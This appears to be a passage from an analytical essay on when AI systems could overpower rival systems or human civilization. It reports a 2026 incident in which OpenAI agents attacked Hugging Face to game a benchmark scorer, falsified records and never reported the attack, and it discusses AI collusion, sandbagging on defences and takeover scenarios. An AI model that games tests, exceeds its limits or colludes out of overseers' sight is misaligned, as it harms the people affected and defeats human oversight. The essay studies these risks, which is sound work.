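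The recovery was partly due to luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR could not find out why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

A more basic objection to taking comfort from these events is that none of the systems was trying to take over, so the events give no direct evidence about whether such an attempt would succeed. At most, they show what happened when systems escaped in pursuit of much smaller goals.

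OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, and METR relied on AI agents to classify most of the OpenAI agents' reasoning, but neither motive has anything to do with taking over. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat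 cautiously.

These motives affect what can be inferred from the detection times. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained entries that agents had falsified, but the agents' reasoning about falsification concerned the scorer, and they rarely seemed to think about hiding from people. They also crashed a service and left tens of thousands of messages behind. A system that wanted to remain free would presumably have drawn less attention, and OpenAI might have needed much longer than twelve days to find it. But OpenAI had switched off safeguards that an escaping system would normally also have to defeat.

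The agents did not respect limits, even though their goal was limited. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. Some had ethical doubts, and one declined to take part for that reason, but doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine that question and to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

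## Danger relative to rival AI systems

A system reaches the rival threshold when it would probably succeed if it tried to permanently overpower opposing AI systems of similar capability. In the formula, the opposition D is the rival systems, the outcome O is their permanent defeat, and t is the time before they catch up. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about this threshold because the agents involved were not fighting AI systems as strong as themselves.

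A system's danger relative to its rivals depends more on its lead over them than on its absolute capability. If every developer's best model became twice as capable overnight, each would be harder to oversee and contain, but none would have gained an advantage over the others.

### Four kinds of advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AI agents could have over people. They differ in how many agents must act and whether they must coordinate.

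| Kind of advantage | Definition | What would prevent it | What must happen for it to end in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other agents | Keeping the rest of the world, including its AI, strong enough to stop any single agent | That one agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to act together | Relying less on AI agents to restrain other agents, or keeping the agents from coordinating | All the agents needed choose to try, and they coordinate |
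| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of agents all seized power within a short period, even without any agreement | Being able to recover from many attempts at nearly the same time | The agents all make their attempts within that short period |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Noticing and reversing each attempt before the next one | Attempts build up over the period faster than people can correct them |

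Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same result in the world. A million such copies could therefore hold a unilateral advantage. If each copy cares only about what happens to itself, they count as a million agents, just as a selfish person's clones would have separate interests.

A coordination advantage is harder to prevent than a unilateral one, because the obvious way to stop one powerful agent is to have others oppose it, and that may not work when the agents are coordinating. A short-term correlation advantage is harder still to prevent, since cutting the agents off from one another does not remove it. Suppose an agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated agent does the same in another. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are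 six months apart, but may fail to contain either if they are three days apart.

Many agents would be unlikely to make their attempts in the same week without a common cause, such as a war or natural disaster that weakened everyone's defences at once. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others, which might hope for a share of the gains or expect much stricter controls if the first agent gets caught.

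A system above the rival threshold is close to having a unilateral advantage, although it would still have to overcome people. The other three kinds of advantage can exist even when every system is below the rival threshold.

### How growth changes a lead

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, described three ways AI capabilities could grow in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same. If they grow faster than that, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. In the worst case, growth comes in a sudden jump. For example, whoever first discovers nanotechnology or a way to multiply computing power by a hundred could use it to find every further improvement before anyone else.

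The first two cases follow from simple equations. Under exponential growth, capability C grows in proportion to itself (dC/dt = rC), so a system that starts 10% ahead of its rival stays 10% ahead. Now suppose that capability feeds back into AI research more strongly, and growth is proportional to the square of capability:

dC/dt = kC², which gives C(t) = C₀ / (1 − kC₀t)

If k is 1 per year and the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, the leader is 83% ahead after 0.8 years and eleven times as capable after 0.9 years. The leader's advantage in capability becomes overwhelming even though the follower still reaches each level about 33 days after the leader did. Soon after 0.9 years, the equation gives an infinite capability, so it can only describe a limited period.

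The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a similar point in 2019 to argue that one project could gain a decisive lead even in a gradual takeoff, a transition to very advanced AI that takes years and has no sudden jump. The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, so competitors may not stay evenly matched even if the transition is gradual. In 1900, a country whose technology was a year behind its neighbour's was hardly weaker for it. If AI speeds up research until a year brings as much progress as several decades used to, a one-year gap might decide a war. Under exponential growth, a project with a seven-week lead is about 2% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every four years, and twice as capable if it doubles every seven weeks.

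Carlsmith also thinks that leads of realistic length could become decisive at a range of takeoff speeds. He says this in replies printed in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), a review of Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. He grants that anyone who believes this has to explain why no person or institution has already taken over the world. He answers that technology was less powerful in the past and changed more slowly, and that power has tended to become more centralised over time.

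The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the question to three lengths of time. The first very capable, power-seeking system needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival (AT, for attack time). The second system appears after a lag (LT) and then needs some time to prepare a defence (DT). In the simplest version of their model, the first system prevails if

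AT < LT + DT

The condition favours the attacker, because the defender has to prepare and also make up for its late start. It also implies that the length of a lead matters only relative to the time an attack takes, so seven weeks would be plenty if an attack took days but useless if it took two years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that an attack would take less time than the lag alone.

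Part of the reasoning comes from computer security. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. They will probably find different flaws, so the attack works. The defender becomes safe only after finding nearly all the flaws, which takes far more effort. With enough effort, the defender may therefore gain the advantage, and rivals that prepared early might survive a stronger attacker.

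Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, leans towards expecting a future with many competing systems. He argues that one system could pull away only if its capability doubled in much less time than its nearest rival needed to catch up. Training a successor now takes three to six months, so a developer with a lead of a few months would complete at most one or two rounds of improvement in that time. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal reduction in a model's prediction errors requires about twice the training resources of the one before. If growth is slower than exponential, a follower's capability rises as a fraction of the leader's. New chips and power supplies also take months or years to arrive, however capable the AI is.

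The leader would then have to turn its capability into control before the others caught up. Sabotaging competitors' training runs through a cyberattack might be quick enough, but winning elections or buying up a market would probably be too slow. Its rivals would also have a reason to join forces before it grew stronger, and a system that could beat any one of them might lose to three together.

Millidge is not very confident in this conclusion, and the part about training time looks weakest. A system that improved by learning as it worked, or by rewriting the software around its own model, would not have to wait months for the next training run.

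### How long leads last

Leads among AI models are currently short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for 98 days.

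Those 17 changes exaggerate how often one company overtook another. In at least three of them, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it is well within the margin of error. With a stricter rule, some leads would last moderately longer. Still, the leading companies seem close. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and each estimate could be off by several points.

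If Millidge is right about training times, seven weeks is too short for a leader to train even one successor before a rival overtakes it. But benchmark scores are a rough guide to what would happen in a conflict. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack or deceive, and the outcome would also depend on how many copies each side could run.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail further behind. They matter to this comparison because they are the rivals that people outside the leading companies could use without permission. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

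The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests and tests with secret questions, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The secret tests may exaggerate it, though, because the people who run them often use Chinese open models through outside hosting services, some of which may degrade the models.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June, which Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on the company. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks.

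The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models. The two institutes later tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown since July.

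### Leads inside a company

Outsiders can usually compare only the models that companies release, so an unreleased system may be well ahead without anyone outside the company knowing. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google system for mathematics that has no score on the index. Epoch AI also dates OpenAI's o3 to its announcement in December 2024, though the version Epoch AI tested came out 117 days later. No model since GPT-4 has held first place for that long.

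Other unreleased models have had real effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. The research model most active in the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased.

A hidden lead can also help a company get further ahead. A company that uses its best model only for its own research benefits from it, while its competitors cannot test it, learn from its outputs or prepare defences against it. If the company keeps its discoveries secret but still learns from everything its competitors publish, the gap will widen, even though public rankings might show a close race the whole time.

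But the competitors may have unreleased models too. If every company holds its best system back for four months, the order of release and the gaps between companies are still roughly right, but the public sees them four months late. The rankings mislead most when one company holds back much more than the rest, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is happening.

### When only AI can restrain AI

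Even if leads stay short and no system can defeat the others, people may still be in danger from all of the systems together. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI agent, A, that people could not stop by themselves with ordinary tools.
2. Only other powerful AI agents, B, C and D, will then be able to restrain it.
3. If B, C and D are strong enough to restrain A, then all four together are stronger than whatever would be left to oppose them.
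4. The four agents are able to act together.

If all four premises are true, A, B, C and D together have a coordination advantage. This would be a first critical try, even if none of them is above the rival threshold.

The second premise could be false. People might restrain A with AI tools that have no goals of their own, such as a program that searches software for flaws, or with technology they can check for themselves. Where defence is much easier than attack, a weak defender may be enough. Carlsmith thinks these options help, but that people will probably come to depend on some agents to restrain others if AI development continues unabated. For instance, defending against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent agent.

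The fourth premise does not follow from the others, since a guard may be able to stop a prisoner without being able to conspire with him. Yudkowsky gives reasons to accept it in points 34 and 35 of his list *AGI Ruin* (2022). In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because people could not reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so could not take part in its agreements.

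Point 35 concerns plans to use one AI against another. A sufficiently advanced AI might examine another's code, or make good guesses about it, and work out whether the other would keep its word, which strangers ordinarily can't do. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could bind itself to share the universe with any checker that approves a dangerous design. The checker could verify this commitment and approve the design, even if the two had never exchanged a message. Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, however carefully people set them against each other.

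One reply is that agents need a way to find each other and reach an agreement. Companies and armies would have strong reasons to keep their systems' code secret from competitors, so it is unclear how systems with different owners would read each other's code. Developers can also monitor the channels their systems use. But a simple channel can be enough, since the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an improvised message board. Those agents all came from one developer, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether systems from competing companies would cooperate.

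Another reply is that whatever helps AIs to trust each other may also help people to oversee them. If one AI can reliably tell from another's code what it will do, overseers could use the same method to check whether a system is misaligned. If the AIs instead plan by email, an overseer could read their messages, or pose as a sympathetic AI and ask to join. Similarly, investigators later used the message board at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done.

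This seems right for systems only slightly more capable than people. It is less convincing for systems far beyond them, because human overseers could not use a method that only a superintelligence can carry out. They could ask another AI to carry it out, but they would then have to trust that AI, which may be one of the conspirators. Carlsmith similarly thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against somewhat superhuman systems but would be difficult against highly superintelligent ones.

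Even when agents can coordinate, every agent whose help is needed for a takeover must be willing to take part. Suppose there are four agents, a takeover needs all of them, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four are misaligned is 1 in 10,000. If the misalignment has a common cause, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Aschenbrenner considers such a joint failure implausible. He expects a world with many different AI systems in which, for example, the American and Chinese armed forces train theirs to fight each other. He argues that it would take an extreme failure for those systems to collaborate instead. He also thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another. Governments could stop shipments of chips to a rogue system or bomb its data centres.

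Carlsmith answers that misalignment across these systems would have an obvious common cause. If nobody has found out how to build aligned systems of this kind, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. Getting a misaligned system to fight in the way its owners want would be nearly as hard as aligning it. Its owners would also want it to win, so they would be tempted to give it more resources and more freedom. A system that is already trained may not need a large share of the world's computing power to be a serious threat, and it could hide, buy or steal what it needs.

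But AI systems that are misaligned with people are not necessarily allies. The staple-maker and the paperclip-maker have different goals, so either might gain by exposing the other. Carlsmith thinks people should try to reward an AI that truthfully reports another's deception, though he expects this to be at best a temporary fix.

### What happened to the chimpanzees

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose one system in ten is aligned. If a single system ends up in control, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for people. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a long war between the systems as the main danger of this outcome, since it might kill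 people as bystanders. They acknowledge that if such wars were frequent, a single system could be safer.

Aschenbrenner is confident for the same reason. In his view, human society already consists of selfish and sometimes dangerous agents, from companies like Amazon to states like China, and competition keeps them in check. He expects competition to restrain misaligned AI systems in much the same way.

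Carlsmith replies with the example of chimpanzees. No single human has taken over the world, and people, companies and countries constantly restrain one another. This competition has done little to protect chimpanzees, because they have far less power than humans as a whole and are too weak to take part in it.

He worries that the same will happen to humans. He imagines a world run by powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks for a different website. They are evenly matched, so none can defeat the rest, and each is below the rival threshold. People have no system that can compete with any of them, and the world's resources go into getting clicks. This can happen even if the systems never cooperate and keep fighting each other, so preventing coordination would not be enough to avoid it.

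Rivalry between AI systems therefore helps people only while people remain strong enough to compete. Carlsmith sees two ways they might do so. They could learn to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which he thinks would solve the problem but might be too difficult. They could also rely on other strengths, such as simpler AI tools, control over computer chips, existing armed forces, and misaligned systems that still do useful work under the right incentives. He regards these strengths as mostly a temporary fix, because the most capable systems would keep improving.

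## Danger relative to a whole civilization that uses AI

A system, or a set of systems acting together, reaches the civilization threshold when it would probably succeed if it tried to take over, despite everything people could use to stop it, including the AI that works for them. In the formula, the opposition D is the AI-assisted civilization, the outcome O is takeover, and t is the time between the first sign of the attempt and the point when resistance would no longer matter.

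Nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the world, so the evidence about this threshold consists mostly of arguments, scenarios and data on how fast defences spread. Testers can, by contrast, check whether a model gets out of a closed environment.

### Three sizes of civilization

"A whole civilization" can mean three different opponents. Humanity without AI is eight billion people with their governments, armies, factories and ordinary software. Humanity with current AI also has the models that firms, governments and individuals already use, however well or badly. Mobilised humanity knows about the threat and treats it as an emergency. Governments could seize or bomb data centres, cut off electricity, and put every available engineer and every trusted model to work on defence.

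How much warning people get determines what a system would have to defeat. Suppose mobilised humanity could beat a certain system but would take two months to mobilise. If the system needs only three weeks to win, it has to defeat humanity with the AI in use on the day the attempt begins. If it needs a year and people notice at the start, it has to defeat mobilised humanity. A system that can prepare in secret therefore needs less capability to win.

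Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposes defining takeover-capable AI by comparison with mobilised humanity. Under this definition, an AI is takeover-capable if plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI meets this condition if it could take over by itself. It also meets the condition if a group of people could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention, though those people would then be in control.

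The definition excludes some systems that are far above the security threshold. For example, a model running unauthorised copies of itself inside OpenAI is not takeover-capable if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. Telling the world about such a model could still prevent a disaster. A public warning is much less useful once a system is takeover-capable, because even an aggressive response might come too late.

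Whether a system falls below Greenblatt's threshold depends largely on which interventions count as plausible. In the discussion of his proposal, a critic asked what could stop China from having a high chance of taking over if no other country could build powerful AI. Indefinitely keeping a large country from developing AI would be extremely difficult. Greenblatt replied that he would count a delay as success. This makes the definition easier to apply, but also means that a system can be below his threshold even when people can only achieve a delay.

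### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of humanity combined even if no single system were smarter than a person. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His argument depends on many copies of AI systems running at once, which would be possible because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

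He assumed that the first system able to do any intellectual work a person can do would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

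One objection is that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that more money would probably be available once the system had shown what it could do, and that computing power keeps getting cheaper.

People could also try to switch the copies off, but Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or use a company's own servers while pretending to do ordinary work. He compares the danger to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

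The argument is weakest where it assumes the copies would coordinate, a premise Karnofsky states openly. If 300 million copies each do what their own users ask, they are working for people rather than acting together against them. To act together, they would need an up-to-date picture of the world, a common plan, and a way to direct millions of copies without people noticing. Their goals might also differ, though Karnofsky thinks systems developed in similar ways would probably resemble one another more than they resemble people.

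He also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one can bring down civilization. He answers that the danger depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This comparison puts all the AIs on one side and humanity without AI on the other. If two-thirds of the copies stayed loyal, the same calculation would give people 200 million extra defenders.

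Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would need a population of this size, but they argue that it would soon have one if it did. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on their book's website, points out that people need decades to raise and train a new person, while a developer can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. A million copies would therefore be running soon after the first AI that could take over with that many was created. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. They also expect an AI to use the factories, robots and laboratories that people have already built, so it would not need to build its own first.

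The time needed depends on hardware. A developer that could run 200,000 copies and doubled its computing capacity every year would need more than two years to reach a million copies, or longer if each copy of the new model required more chips. A developer that already had enough chips could start a million copies in minutes.

### When people use AI too

People can copy a loyal AI system as quickly as a disloyal one, so the comparison should include the defenders and their AI as well as the attackers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the defenders' side central in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters much more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are vastly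 more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, the right comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI system would be more intelligent than those people.

They accept some exceptions. In chess, where calculating speed is decisive, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the move it suggests. But they think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits everyone's accuracy. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test, because an experiment in which people change an opinion or give up £20 is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk an official into a ruinous decision.

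The chess example supports their case more than it seems to. Someone who always follows an AI's advice is about as strong as that AI, so people need not lose a contest just because they are slower or less clever than their opponent. But they will probably lose if the AI advising them is working for the other side.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. They find this reassuring because they expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. But slow adoption also delays defences. If hospitals take ten years to adopt AI, they will spend much of that time without the protection it could give them, and an attacker does not have to wait for them. The essay also excludes military AI, so it leaves open whether a civilization could resist an AI that controlled an army.

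Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), also compare AI with people who have AI. They distinguish short-term AI, which does work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which plans over years. They argue that a takeover would need long-term AI, which would have to defeat people assisted by short-term AI. It would therefore have to be stronger than humanity at the time of the attempt, not just stronger than humanity is today.

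Barak and Edelman doubt that AI that plans for the long term would have a large advantage, because the future becomes less predictable the further ahead anyone plans. The best weather models are much better than simple rules for a few days ahead, but not for more distant dates. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Those who later ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and those who became doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that intelligence is not the main factor in a leader's success, but it is weak evidence about systems far more capable than any of these men.

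A takeover might not require accurate predictions years ahead, either. A system could proceed in short steps, checking the result of each and changing its plan accordingly. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking, and a series of successful hacks might be enough to carry out much of the plan.

Their proposal would help with defence because an AI with only short-term goals has no reason to join a takeover, so people could rely on its help. But such an AI may still do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were only trying to get a passing score on a test. Barak and Edelman also acknowledge that developers could accidentally give an AI long-term goals by training it on short tasks.

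### Buterin and Kokotajlo on AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its pessimistic ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. A system called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

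Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though the scenario also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

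Kokotajlo replied in comments on a copy of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He sees no contradiction, because he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. New technologies appear, but almost all come from AIs working towards misaligned goals at OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Most of the disagreements between Buterin and Kokotajlo about particular defences arise because people have a strong AI of their own in Buterin's version but not in Kokotajlo's.

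Buterin starts with biology, where he proposes cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, testing people automatically so that they learn of an infection within hours, and strengthening their immune systems. He estimates that these measures would reduce the spread of disease by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in all. He gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so a reduction near the top of his range might stop it but a tenfold reduction would not.

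He would also have machines constantly read the genetic sequences of microbes in the environment, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before it had infected everyone. He adds that by 2030, a world with the scenario's technology ought to have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as needed. These measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he thinks neither could give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

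Kokotajlo agrees that a rival, aligned superintelligence could prepare such defences in time. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, the only systems able to design the wearable device would sabotage it. He concedes that a real conflict would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the one in *AI 2027*, and might be a messy war. He still expects the AI to win if both its developer and the American government trust it.

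Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. If only an attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find many flaws. But if everyone has one, software developers can use it to remove the flaws before release. He expects some flaws to remain in unimportant programs, and where people have trouble specifying what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed could not write secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. He also cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, though the figures come from an AI-written survey and are weak evidence.

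Kokotajlo questions how much people would achieve by securing their software, though he doesn't dispute that they could do it. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the United States and China, the two largest economies. He agrees that good defences could prevent a sudden total victory, but doesn't think they would prevent Consensus-1 from winning the war.

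Buterin had partly anticipated this problem. He says his defences work only if local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it does not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks physical security may or may not end up under local control, depending on choices governments will make soon. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build its forces to be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He predicts it won't, because doing so would slow the country down in its race with China and because its leaders will trust the AI by then.

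Buterin's last example is persuasion. He wants each person to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation, as a Taiwanese app already warns of scams and rumours. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyser only slightly less capable. If there is too little time to equip everyone, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers. Kokotajlo asks who would supply the analyser. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's systems might be capable enough, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust them anyway.

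The two also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind the leading AI would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI. But he thinks aligning an AI would probably delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another researcher who joined the discussion, replied that a six-month delay seemed tolerable, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

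Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position would be reluctant to attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. This deterrence depends on the AI having something to lose, so an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might attack anyway.

Buterin and Kokotajlo both think slower progress would give defences more time, and both worry about plans that rely on a single dominant AI. But Buterin mainly wants to make people harder to harm, while Kokotajlo doubts that this is always possible. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks people may be able to live with some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones are aligned.

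Buterin's criticism exposed a gap in *AI 2027*, which had not explained what happened to everyone else's AI. Kokotajlo's explanation works only if power becomes concentrated in a few companies and all of their best systems are misaligned. So far, that concentration has not happened. The short leads on Epoch AI's index suggest that the leading companies are within three months of each other, as Kokotajlo hoped. But short leads are not evidence that any of these companies' future systems will be aligned, and the race could look very different once AI does most of the research.

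### AI that exists and AI in use

A defence that people could build with AI protects nobody until someone builds and installs it. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead.

Surveys of American firms give a rough idea of how slowly firms adopt available AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 22% by the end of July, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026). At that rate, only about one more firm in a hundred starts using AI in the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau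 broadened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Larger firms use AI more, so the firms that used it in the winter employed 32% of workers. But many firms that use AI do very little with it. In a February survey described by Tran, about half of the businesses that used AI did not seem to use it for any of the listed tasks. The gap is even wider among 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, who are not typical of small-business owners in general. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

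Cheaper models would not solve the problem. When the New York Fed asked firms in August 2026 why they had not adopted AI, the firms mentioned cost least often. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and about a third lacked staff with the right skills. In an emergency, managers might set aside their worries about accuracy, but they could not train staff overnight. So even if humanity mobilised, it would at first have much less help from AI than one would expect from the number of available models.

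The share of firms using AI is only a crude measure of defence, because a bakery that doesn't use AI adds little risk. A few cloud providers and software makers matter far more, since one update from them can protect millions of computers. Physical defences spread more slowly. If Buterin's air filters were installed only in the places where half of all infections happen, they would reduce transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Together with his other two measures, they would reduce it by a factor of about 7 instead of 18, which is too little to stop measles.

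### Net capacity

AI that people do use may still fail them, or even help the attacker. A civilization's net capacity is what it can still bring to bear after subtracting the AI help that might fail or change sides:

N = H + A − F − S

H is the strength of people and their ordinary tools, A is all the AI help they have, F is the part that fails, and S is the part that changes sides. If the attacker's own strength is X, the civilization is stronger as long as

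H + A − F − S > X + S

S appears on both sides because AI that defects also strengthens the attacker. Suppose H is 100, A is 300 and X is 150. If AI help only fails, the civilization stays stronger than the attacker until it has lost 250 of its 300 units of AI help, but if the help defects, it stays stronger only until it has lost 125. These numbers are invented, but in this simple model defection is always twice as damaging as failure.

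When all the AI defects, only H is left, which is the humanity without AI that Karnofsky had in mind. When none of it fails or defects, people have the full benefit of their tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. An average of the two can mislead. If there is a 10% chance that all the AI defects together and otherwise none does, average net capacity is 370, but it is only 100 if the AI defects. Adding more AI of the same kind raises the average but makes the bad case worse. The bad case gets worse still if people forget how to do the work they have handed over, because H then falls as well.

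AI help can also fail without anyone noticing. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in reply to Buterin. The defensive technologies in Buterin's argument would all come from AI, and in *AI 2027* the best AIs are allied with each other. If one of those technologies would prevent a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Davidson thought people might catch an AI holding back on defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make their own list. If the experts had a good idea the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that threatened its plans. Some employees would become suspicious, but not enough would agree on what the omission meant.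 He accepted that the outcome would be different if the whole company wanted these defences and distrusted its AI.

Their disagreement therefore depends on whether the company's leaders trust the AI. Davidson's test also requires experts who can recognise a good defence without the AI's help. That seems realistic for air filters but much less so for technology that no person understands.

### One undefended domain

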